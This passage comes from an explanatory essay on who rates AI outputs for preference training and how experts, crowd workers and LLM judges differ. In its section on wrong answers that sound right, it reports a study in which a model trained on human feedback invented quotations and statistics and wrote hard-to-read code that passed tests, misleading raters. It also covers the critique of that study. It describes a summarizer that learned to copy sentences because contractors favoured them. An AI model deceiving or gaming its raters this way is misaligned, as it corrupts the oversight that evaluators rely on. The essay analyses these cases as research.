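Jha checked the method on the six real models, but the check is weaker than it looks. The formula gives a 28% chance of some change in the ranking of six evenly spaced models, and resampling the real comparisons also changed the ranking 28% of the time. But the real models were not evenly spaced. Two were only 0.8 points apart, and the formula gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping. With all the real gaps, the formula gives about a 60% chance of some change, so the match at 28% looks like a coincidence. It is still reasonable to expect that changing the raters will reorder a long ranking of closely matched models, but 0.86 is a rough estimate.

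A stable ranking is also weak evidence about training, which uses individual verdicts. Jha suggests that reward models will learn the differences between pools but did not train one to test this. Random reversals should partly cancel in training too, because a reward model fits many comparisons at once, but a preference that most of a pool shares would not.

### Trained writers and general readers

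Fiction provides a clear example of a shared preference. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared pairs of passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. A trained writer wrote one passage in each pair, and ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini generated the other. The readers did not know which was which.

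When the models worked from the same instructions as the human writers, the trained writers preferred the human passages and the general readers preferred the AI ones. The published odds ratios for writing quality, 0.13 and 1.82, imply that the trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the AI passage therefore scores one point lower than the human passage for the trained writers and 0.3 points higher for the general readers. Training an assistant with a reward model fitted to one group's choices would push it away from the prose that the other group liked.

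The trained writers marked down passages that AI-detection software recognised as machine-written, partly because of the clichés in them, while the general readers did not. The general readers barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.08 against 0.41 for the trained writers, but on average their votes still clearly favoured the AI writing. A group's ratings can therefore look random on single items and still train a reward model towards a consistent preference.

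The trained writers may not have been neutral, because they had also written the human passages. Nobody judged their own work, but they were comparing their peers' writing with a machine's. The split between the two groups also depended on how the AI passages were produced. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, both groups preferred its writing, the trained writers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

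Earlier research on fiction suggests the same. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two studies in which average readers rated AI above human writers and two in which literary experts preferred the human writers. The human writers also differed between those studies, so readers' expertise may not fully explain the contrast.

### Which raters LLM judges resemble

Developers often justify using an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, without specifying which people. Jha had three open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google, judge samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and the agreement figures below cover only the pairs on which its verdicts were consistent.

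| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers | Pairs reversed when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd workers, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, but the evidence for this difference is not strong. In Jha's main analysis, which was chosen in advance and used all the pairs, the gaps were only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the margins of error for two judges reached zero. Other choices mattered more than the pool of raters. Changing only the format of one judge's verdicts made it contradict itself on more than half of 500 pairs.

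Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found a larger gap in the same direction. They asked ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and two groups of ten lay people to compare answers to questions in those two fields. A GPT-4 judge agreed with the lay people about 80% of the time, with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60% of the time. Each field had only 25 questions, so these gaps amount to four or five questions.

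One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the person a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often overlooked such problems and treated more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client.

In several other studies, the judge was closer to the trained raters:

- In *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 76% of the time and with the fact-checking students 76% to 81% of the time.
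- At Baichuan, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the internal and outside raters had disagreed. It matched the internal raters on 64% and the outside raters on 44%.
- Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts, a group of crowd workers and several models score 200 supportive conversations. The typical weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median score. The crowd workers were less reliable.
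- Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, found that ChatGPT matched trained research assistants about 25 points more often than crowd workers did when sorting tweets and news articles into categories.
- *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gave 165 US crowd workers written rules for classifying texts. They agreed with the original human raters consistently less than language models did.

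One possible explanation is that the studies of empathy and text classification gave people and models the same written definitions to apply. Kumar and colleagues note that crowd workers on short tasks tend not to read complex guidelines. A model processes the whole guideline. When asked only which answer is better, a model judge has to rely more on preferences from its own training. Jha suggests that for open models those preferences come mainly from paid crowd workers, but had no records of the training data to test this. Written definitions do not neatly explain the *Chatbot Arena* result, because its judge also gave overall preferences.

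The Baichuan agreement rates also come from different sets of pairs. The outside raters' 70% agreement with the internal raters covers all 209 pairs, while the AI judge's 64% covers only pairs picked because people had disagreed about them. Yan and colleagues compare the two rates and conclude that AI feedback is less consistent with experts than human feedback is, so that conclusion needs caution.

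### OpenAI's copying summarizer

Contractors and researchers applied different standards in an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers hired contractors through Scale AI to choose the best of four texts, which either continued a passage from a book in a positive tone or summarised a Reddit post. Two of the researchers later labelled 100 of the same items for each task. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

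| Who agreed with whom | Positive tone | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Two contractors | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a contractor | 44% | 38% |

On summaries, contractors agreed with each other more than they agreed with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard of their own, although the margins of error (two points for contractors and five for researchers) nearly overlap.

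The model trained on 60,000 of these judgements learned to copy whole sentences from the original, which made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. The contractors preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they preferred the first three sentences of the original to the model's summaries.

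Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. They told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found 26 accurate from the copying model and 8 from a model trained only on human-written examples. Contractors may also have used copying as a shortcut, because spotting a copied sentence is quicker than checking a paraphrase. The second explanation better fits the contractors' preference for copied sentences over human-written summaries.

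Careless rating was harder to catch because contractors rated new answers while the model was still training. By the time Scale AI identified a careless rater, some of that person's judgements had already influenced the model. Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect later judgements in batches, which would leave time to check them.

In its 2020 summarization project, OpenAI worked in batches and taught its contractors the researchers' standard. If raters chose every option equally often, the 77% agreement between contractors and researchers corresponds to a kappa of 0.54, up from 0.17 for Reddit summaries in 2019. Agreement between researchers hardly changed, at 0.46 and 0.48. OpenAI changed the instructions, supervision and task together, so the figures can't show which change brought the contractors closer to the researchers.

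## Tests against known answers and professional standards

When contractors and experts prefer different answers, a question with a known answer can show who is right. One of the clearest tests is GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. It puts highly skilled people from outside the field at 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

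Raters usually compare two answers instead of choosing among four, so these scores need converting. If each person either knows the answer or guesses at random, an outsider who scores 34% knows 12% of the answers, because 0.12 + 0.88/4 = 0.34, and an expert who scores 65% knows 53%. Given one right and one wrong answer, the outsider would pick the right one 56% of the time and the expert 77%. These estimates are rough because people guess plausible wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and an assistant's explanation can help or mislead a rater.

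AI models have since overtaken the experts. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that leading models passed the expert range within about a year. Vals AI's results page *GPQA Diamond*, which the company no longer updates with new models, showed a top score of 95.45% on 1 September 2026 for GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions. The experts' 65% on the full set is not a fair comparison, because Diamond includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Even so, a typical specialist can no longer do much to check the best models' answers to science questions that have one short right answer.

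The answer keys can also be wrong, because experts write them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of six benchmarks by physics professors and graduate researchers, with each problem checked by someone who worked in its subfield. On three benchmarks built from published exercises, the auditors traced 148 of 152 apparent model errors to the benchmark or its automatic grader. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter theory questions contributed by experts, the auditors repaired 29 questions and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

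Their result for the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, another set of expert questions, is less informative. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the audit kept only 116 of the 202 questions. The model got the equivalent of about 95 questions right before the audit and 91 after it, so the percentage rose because the auditors removed questions. They also reviewed only questions the model failed on every attempt, which makes a rise likely whatever the quality of the questions.

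### How many non-experts equal one expert

A developer who can't afford experts can ask several general raters and keep the majority verdict. If five raters are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If five raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority answer is right 84% of the time, about as often as one expert who is right 85% of the time. The five raters may also be cheaper. At the rates quoted earlier, an hour from each of five general raters costs $105 in total, compared with $170 for an hour from a physicist.

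Adding raters reduces random error but not the error they share. If a wrong answer is so persuasive that each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%.

A rater's average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the comparisons and 40% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer is persuasive. Their average accuracy is 70%, but a majority of five is right only 79% of the time, compared with 84% if each rater were 70% accurate on every comparison. Persuasive answers cause half of a single rater's mistakes and 80% of the majority's. These mistakes are worse for training than the others because a reward model can learn to score a persuasive style highly.

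On questions as hard as GPQA's, replacing an expert with a vote among outsiders would be expensive. If each outsider is right 56% of the time, the majority vote of five is right only 61% of the time, and it would take about 37 outsiders to match one expert who is right 77% of the time. These figures assume that the outsiders make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if they all read the same search results.

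### Wrong answers that sound right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human preferences makes a model's errors more persuasive. They hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about a long passage. Each answer gave one of two options and an argument for it, and the rater had three minutes to decide which option was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

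The researchers measured the raters' mistakes on answers from before and after reinforcement learning:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved | All verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage | Scores from a model of human verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions on a passage | Scores from a model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
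| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The model's answers were hardly more accurate after training. In the first setting, raters ended up right only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If that rate held for every question, a majority vote of five raters would be right 34% of the time. The trained model invented quotations and statistics to support its choice, and its arguments no longer contained contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the students wrote.

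Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the code cut passages to about a tenth of their average length, which left the model without enough information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward arguments for being convincing but not for being correct. When they reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

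They then corrected the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes. With the full passage, a newer base model and room to reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human ratings or correct the other two settings. In the programming task, the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

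Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many companies cut long texts in training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. But a rater with three minutes can still look up a quotation in the passage, which the reward model could not do.

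The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but the human ratings are still informative. People with relevant skills, paid extra for accuracy, approved about two thirds of the wrong answers about passages when the arguments were good and they had only three minutes. The passages run to nearly 4,000 words, too long to read properly in that time. Wen and colleagues did not compare raters with different levels of skill, so their results can't show how much a specialist would have helped.

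### Physicians and HealthBench

Much of medicine has no answer key, so HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses physicians' judgement as the standard. A panel of 262 physicians wrote rubrics for answers to health questions, and a language model marks each criterion as met or not met. To check the model's marks, OpenAI also had physicians mark answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations.

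Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. Usually two physicians checked the same answer against the same criterion, and they split in 22.5% of cases. An agreement rate of 77.5% sounds high, but the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance:

p_e = 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65

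Kappa is then about 0.36. The unfiltered preference datasets described earlier had weighted kappas between 0.27 and 0.49, so physicians with written criteria were not obviously more consistent than contractors choosing between answers. HealthBench's own analysis, which counts agreement differently, found 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, and agreement in the same range between physicians and the AI grader, GPT-4.1.

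Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points, so filtering out unusual raters, as Nvidia did, would have achieved very little here. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation, and Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. Judging from the rate of disagreement, about a quarter of this remainder reflects differences between answers that physicians agree on, since some answers meet a criterion and others don't. Borgohain and Mariathas are therefore too pessimistic in treating the whole remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement.

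Missing information made a larger difference to whether physicians agreed than medical uncertainty did. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of physicians disagreeing were 2.55 times as high as for a conversation with no uncertainty, but they were no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Physicians also disagreed most, in 30% of cases, on criteria about whether the model should seek more context. The person who asked the question could often have supplied the missing information, but a physician reading the transcript could not. This effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

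Physicians who worked within their apparent specialty disagreed as often as those outside it. The test was weak, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked. HealthBench also had no lay raters marking the same answers, so it can't show how much medical training improves a rater's judgment.

### Lay and professional judgement in other fields

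The evidence from law is indirect. For *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then described it from memory to an AI legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential, compared with 68.1% for the others, though the two groups' descriptions were similar in length. The study tested how people ask for advice, not how they rate it. But someone who doesn't know that a fact matters probably won't notice when an answer leaves it out.

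Legal experts do not fully agree with each other. In *LEXam* (2025), three of them scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.70. Correlation does not measure differences in strictness, so an examiner who always gave two points less than a colleague would still correlate perfectly with that colleague. On 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, a group of LLM judges came closer to the average of two experts than the third expert did. Combining several judges' scores cancels out some of their random errors, so the group could do this without knowing more law than the experts.

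In programming, a computer can do much of the checking. The students hired by Wen and colleagues misjudged 31% of programs even before the model was trained with reinforcement learning. In a pilot they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had about 34. A programmer's knowledge is probably better used to write a thorough set of tests, which can check any number of programs, than to read each program in ten minutes.

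Studies of AI answers to mental health questions give different results depending on what the raters judge. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both general users and licensed therapists rated AI answers higher than therapists' answers for qualities such as clarity, encouragement and respect. People who recognised the AI answers still rated them higher. Anyone can judge whether an answer is clear and kind, but a reader without clinical training could easily miss the problem raised by the psychologist in Szymanski's study, who objected to a diagnosis based on two vague symptoms.

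Trained writers also notice stylistic differences that general readers miss, which makes them the better choice for judging whether an imitation is faithful. Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose trained and general readers disagreed about the quality of AI fiction, also asked them which passage was closer to a named author's style, a question closer to having a right answer. The trained readers chose the ordinary chatbots' passages only about 29% of the time, and they agreed with each other more than they had about quality, with a kappa of 0.58. The general readers chose the AI passage about half the time and agreed with each other much less, with a kappa of 0.10.

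In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers preferred human passages to those of ordinary chatbots 82.7% of the time, while 131 lay judges preferred the AI passages. The study's design closely resembles the earlier one's, so it adds little independent support. The trained writers' judgments could be the wrong target for a publisher that wants prose that sells to the general public. *The Reader is the Metric* describes a group made up largely of lay readers who put more weight on accessible text and rich language. Such readers aren't misapplying the experts' standard, because they want something else from a story.

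### Experts without a fixed standard

Experts are least reliable where their profession has no settled standard. In MultiPref, two experts judging the same pair of answers gave different verdicts half the time. An expert's own judgement can also change. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. When they rescored some of the proposals three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same.

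That figure is less bad than it sounds, because every score that changed moved by just one point. The reported shares (37.5% unchanged, 25% lower and 37.5% higher) are exact eighths, so the check may have covered as few as eight scores.

Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to explain how they scored, then tried to make a small language model imitate each of them. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of their background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine, by as much as 13 percentage points. The experts may have relied on knowledge they could not put into words, or their explanations, written after the scoring, may have been rationalisations. The method may also explain the result, because the researchers inserted the criteria by editing a model with 8 billion parameters, which is quite different from giving a strong model a checklist to follow.

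### Why experts write rubrics

Despite that warning, developers increasingly ask experts to write grading criteria, or rubrics, instead of choosing between answers, mainly because rubrics apply to every answer the model tries, not just one pair.

A physician might write a rubric for the ibuprofen question that gives five points for warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, three for asking which tablets the person takes, and two for staying under 100 words. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. The friendly yes gets 2/10 and the longer, cautious reply gets 8/10. A third answer that meets all three criteria gets 10/10 without the physician having to see it.

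A language model usually does the marking, so the developer pays for the expert's time once. HealthBench gives some support for using a model this way, as its AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The practice is already common in testing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes an index of nine tests, three of which use rubrics to mark work on office tasks, long documents and code. In the coding test, an answer that fails any essential check scores zero. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests borrowing standards that professionals already use to judge each other's work. It gives the example of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'.

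Rubrics also show the developer what the expert valued. If an expert prefers a cautious answer, the reason could be the warning it gives, the question it asks or just its length, and a reward model trained on that preference may reward the wrong one. If a rubric gives two points for brevity, the developer can see that and change it.

The drawback is that a mistake in an expert's rubric affects every answer graded with it. Suppose the person asking about ibuprofen says that a pharmacist has already cleared it. If the physician did not allow for this, every short confirmation loses eight points, and training pushes the model to repeat a warning that the person doesn't need. When experts compare answers, one who overlooks the pharmacist gets one comparison wrong and the next may catch the problem, but with a single rubric, no second expert's judgment offsets the mistake.

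Criteria also leave room for interpretation. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed slightly more over criteria that contained more value judgements. Kumar and colleagues found that experts on empathy agreed most about clear, observable behaviour and less about subjective qualities. "Asks which tablets the person takes" is easier to mark consistently than "shows appropriate concern", but a model can learn to ask the question without using the reply. If a rubric has only criteria that are easy to mark, training may leave out part of what the developer hired the expert to judge.

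## Surveys of who paid raters are and what they believe

Many of the judgements that developers collect can't be checked against an answer key or professional standard. In these cases the training data depends on the raters' own opinions, so it matters who the raters are. AI companies have published little about them, and most of the detailed counts date from 2022.

### Published counts of raters

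In an appendix to the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report a voluntary, anonymous survey of their team of about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who replied, 14 were under 35 and 17 had a university degree. The percentages for nationality are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Because about half the team didn't reply, the share of the whole team under 35 could be anywhere from roughly 35%, if everyone who didn't reply was 35 or older, to 88%, if they were all younger.

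Anthropic's figures come from two projects. Bai and colleagues list 115 general crowd workers and 28 selected workers who got more detailed instructions from the company. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) covers 324 US crowd workers whom Anthropic paid to provoke its models into harmful answers, and compares them with the US census.

| Group | People surveyed | Under 35 | With a degree | White |
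|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors, 2022 | 19 of about 40 | 74% | 89% | 32% |
| Anthropic, general crowd workers, 2022 | 115 | 25% | 64% | 82% |
| Anthropic, selected crowd workers, 2022 | 28 | 46% | 71% | 68% |
| Anthropic, crowd workers provoking harmful answers, 2022 | 324 | not given | 66% | 79% |
| US population, census | – | – | 33% | 76% |

Surveys usually count each worker once, but some workers produce much more of a dataset than others. In the project on harmful answers, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced around 80% of the attacks. If those 50 were unusual, averages for the whole group are a poor guide to who produced most of the data.

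Google published similar tables for LaMDA, an early chatbot model. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that 116 people labelled conversations for safety. It says the crowd workers included too many people aged 25 to 34 and "may not be fully reflective of the user base". The 86% response rate it gives is for the 106 volunteers who chatted with the model, not the safety raters.

Nvidia's raters have the widest geographical spread. Wang and colleagues report that the 6,400 raters for HelpSteer3 came from 77 countries and regions. But some countries may have supplied many more judgements than others, and only a fifth of the pairs were in languages other than English.

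*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a more recent survey of US workers by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers from 28 vendors, including AI trainers, search raters and content moderators. Of those who answered, 52% were women and 80% were White. A third of respondents reported a disability, compared with 8% of Anthropic's general crowd workers, and some said in interviews that they chose the work because they could do it from home.

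About three quarters of the workers surveyed worried that AI spreads disinformation, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's jobs. These figures may not hold for data workers in general. The organisers posted the survey on social media and shared it through worker networks, so it has no meaningful response rate, and people with grievances were probably more likely to fill it in.

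None of this describes the people who now rate answers for the leading companies. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google figures predate the shift to specialists. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), a commentary on RLHF, also relies on the InstructGPT appendix because OpenAI had disclosed so little since. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say there isn't enough public data to establish even the size of the workforce.

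### Raters, the public and users

Raters in the United States differ from the public mainly in education. Anthropic's crowd workers were twice as likely as other Americans to have a degree, while the share who were White was close to the census figure. OpenAI's contractors are harder to compare with any single country's population because they came from ten countries.

Raters differ from users partly in age. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's usage records, found that people under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. None of Anthropic's 115 general crowd workers was under 25. The figures are three years apart and come from different companies, but a pool like Anthropic's would include almost none of the young adults who send so many of ChatGPT's messages.

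Raters may also have little experience with language models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 people on Prolific in late 2023. Most had used a language model, some only inside another product, but just 7% used one every day. That share has surely risen since.

Experts differ from both groups by design. The degree that HelpSteer3 required for rating science and mathematics excludes at least two thirds of American adults and probably many users.

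These gaps affect training only if the groups judge answers differently. For a trait that divides people into two groups, the error in a pool's average verdict is

error = (share of the group in the pool − share in the population) × (difference between the groups' preferences)

If graduates chose the cautious ibuprofen answer 10 percentage points more often than other people, a pool with 66% graduates instead of 33% would overstate support for that answer by 3.3 percentage points. If the population were evenly split, the reward model would score the cautious answer 0.13 points higher, a very small difference.

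Replacing general raters with experts has a much larger effect, because the experts' share of the pool rises from almost nothing to 100%. The data then shifts by the full difference between the two groups' preferences, which was 30 points in the fiction study described earlier.

### Group differences in safety ratings

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset that Google Research built to measure how much groups differ in their judgments of safety. In the part the paper describes in most detail, 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers aimed for equal numbers from three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They dropped 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 answered 16 questions about each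 conversation, and a rater's overall rating was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any possible harm.

In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The history of lynching in the United States makes that difference easy to believe, but the example was hand-picked from 350 conversations, and a few gaps this wide would appear by chance even if both groups had the same views.

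Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for patterns across the whole dataset, in which 252 people in the United States and India gave about 101,000 ratings of 1,340 conversations. Their statistical model accounts for some raters being stricter than others and some conversations being worse.

Race alone made little clear difference. With other traits held constant, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating was below 12.5% for White, Black, East Asian, South Asian, Latine and Indigenous raters. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. By the model's estimates, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to see a problem. These estimates rest on few people, since the dataset has only 24 East Asian raters, men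 and women combined. The result for age is unclear because, according to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a figure caption, they gave fewer "unsafe" ones.

The published figures also don't separate out how much of the variation these traits explain in total. Race, gender, age, education and the round of data collection together account for 28%, or 30% when race is allowed to interact with the others. But the round made the largest difference, and the last round used different conversations and only US raters. The raters' traits alone must therefore explain less than 28%.

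Google's in-house safety specialists, who write the guidelines for raters, labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. The specialists said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%. The crowd was more lenient even though one "yes" among 16 answers was enough to make a rating unsafe. A developer who replaced the crowd with these specialists would get a stricter model, but the public might not consider it safer, because the specialists may have been enforcing company policy rather than expressing their own views.

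### What people say they want from a model

DICES records who its raters are but not what they value, while Kirk and colleagues asked about both. Their 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and included samples meant to represent the populations of Britain and the United States. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. The participants still skewed White, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

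Each participant first rated how important various qualities are in an AI model, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked to several of the 21 models about subjects they chose and scored the answers. Because they wrote their own requests, they were more like ordinary users than most paid raters are. The researchers did not define a good answer, but they did ask participants to devote some conversations to their values or to a controversial subject.

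Almost everyone wanted a model to be factual, fluent and helpful. Average scores for these qualities were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points. Participants' average score for whether a model should reflect their own values was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. If the scores were normally distributed, as they nearly were, about 44% of participants were below the midpoint. A developer who recruits a more varied pool to represent more people's values would be doing something many of those people don't consider important.

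Participants' stated preferences were also only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices. Someone who rated creativity as very important in the survey might not give it as a reason for preferring an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the models, the conversations or the design of the task may have obscured the link. Even so, a questionnaire about values seems a poor substitute for observing how people rate answers.

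Identity had some influence on what people talked about, but people from a mixture of backgrounds discussed every topic. Asking people to discuss values or controversy also changed the topics significantly. A developer who wants judgements on contested subjects therefore has to ask for them, as well as recruit a varied group of people.

### Predicting one person's ratings

If demographic traits strongly shaped ratings, knowing a person's traits should help predict their ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* on five datasets, including the 350 DICES conversations. Across these datasets, 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict each person's rating, using the same kind of design as a reward model. One version received only the text,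 while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number, or both.

Raters' traits slightly improved the model's predictions of how raters in its training data would judge new texts, and their identification numbers improved those predictions much more. Adding the traits to the identification numbers made no substantial difference. For raters who were not in the training data, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

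The small gain for familiar raters was misleading because it came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the dataset, so their descriptions identified them individually. For example, the model had learned how one particular 42-year-old Hispanic woman with a degree rates texts, but little about how such women rate them in general.

This result is compatible with real differences between groups. In the lynching conversation, where the gap between groups is unusually wide, guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every White rater would be right for only 32 of the 48 people. Smaller gaps are almost useless for predicting individuals but can still affect training. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer the cautious ibuprofen answer. Guessing a person's choice from their group would be right only 55% of the time. A reward model trained on the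 first group alone would score the cautious answer 0.2 points above the alternative, while one trained on the second alone would score it 0.2 points below.

*Beyond Demographics* shows that filling demographic quotas does little to capture the range of individual opinion. Two people of the same age, gender, race and education can disagree about as much as two people chosen at random. The paper doesn't rule out that a pool's demographic make-up affects its average opinion.

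Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, made better use of the same traits by building a model with separate components that can specialise in different groups of raters. The model did especially well on three datasets where raters disagreed a lot. On the largest, in which 17,172 people judged whether online comments were toxic, it outperformed every model it was compared with for every demographic group. Orlikowski and colleagues had at most 1,481 raters for any task, which may be too few to learn group patterns.

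Xu and colleagues' model also receives each rater's identity, and on four of the five datasets at least 85% of the raters in the test data had appeared in the training data. Some of its success may therefore come from recognising individuals. On the DICES conversations, a Llama model of the kind Orlikowski and colleagues used did better than Xu and colleagues' model, and Xu and colleagues describe the influence of demographics there as minimal. The two studies agree that demographic traits do little to help predict who will call a chatbot's answer unsafe.

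Raters' attitudes may predict their ratings better than their demographic traits do. Orlikowski and colleagues cite another study that found this for opinions on the subject being rated. Developers can select for such opinions without intending to. For legal reasons, OpenAI could not choose its InstructGPT contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to judge. It also set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers on its screening test. Screening like this can produce a pool of raters from varied countries who make fairly similar judgements.

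### Opinion polls put to language models

Some researchers have looked for raters' opinions in the trained model itself. The best-known early attempt, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), put multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to language models and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. It then compared those probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Models that had only learned to predict text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to liberals and to people with more education and higher incomes.

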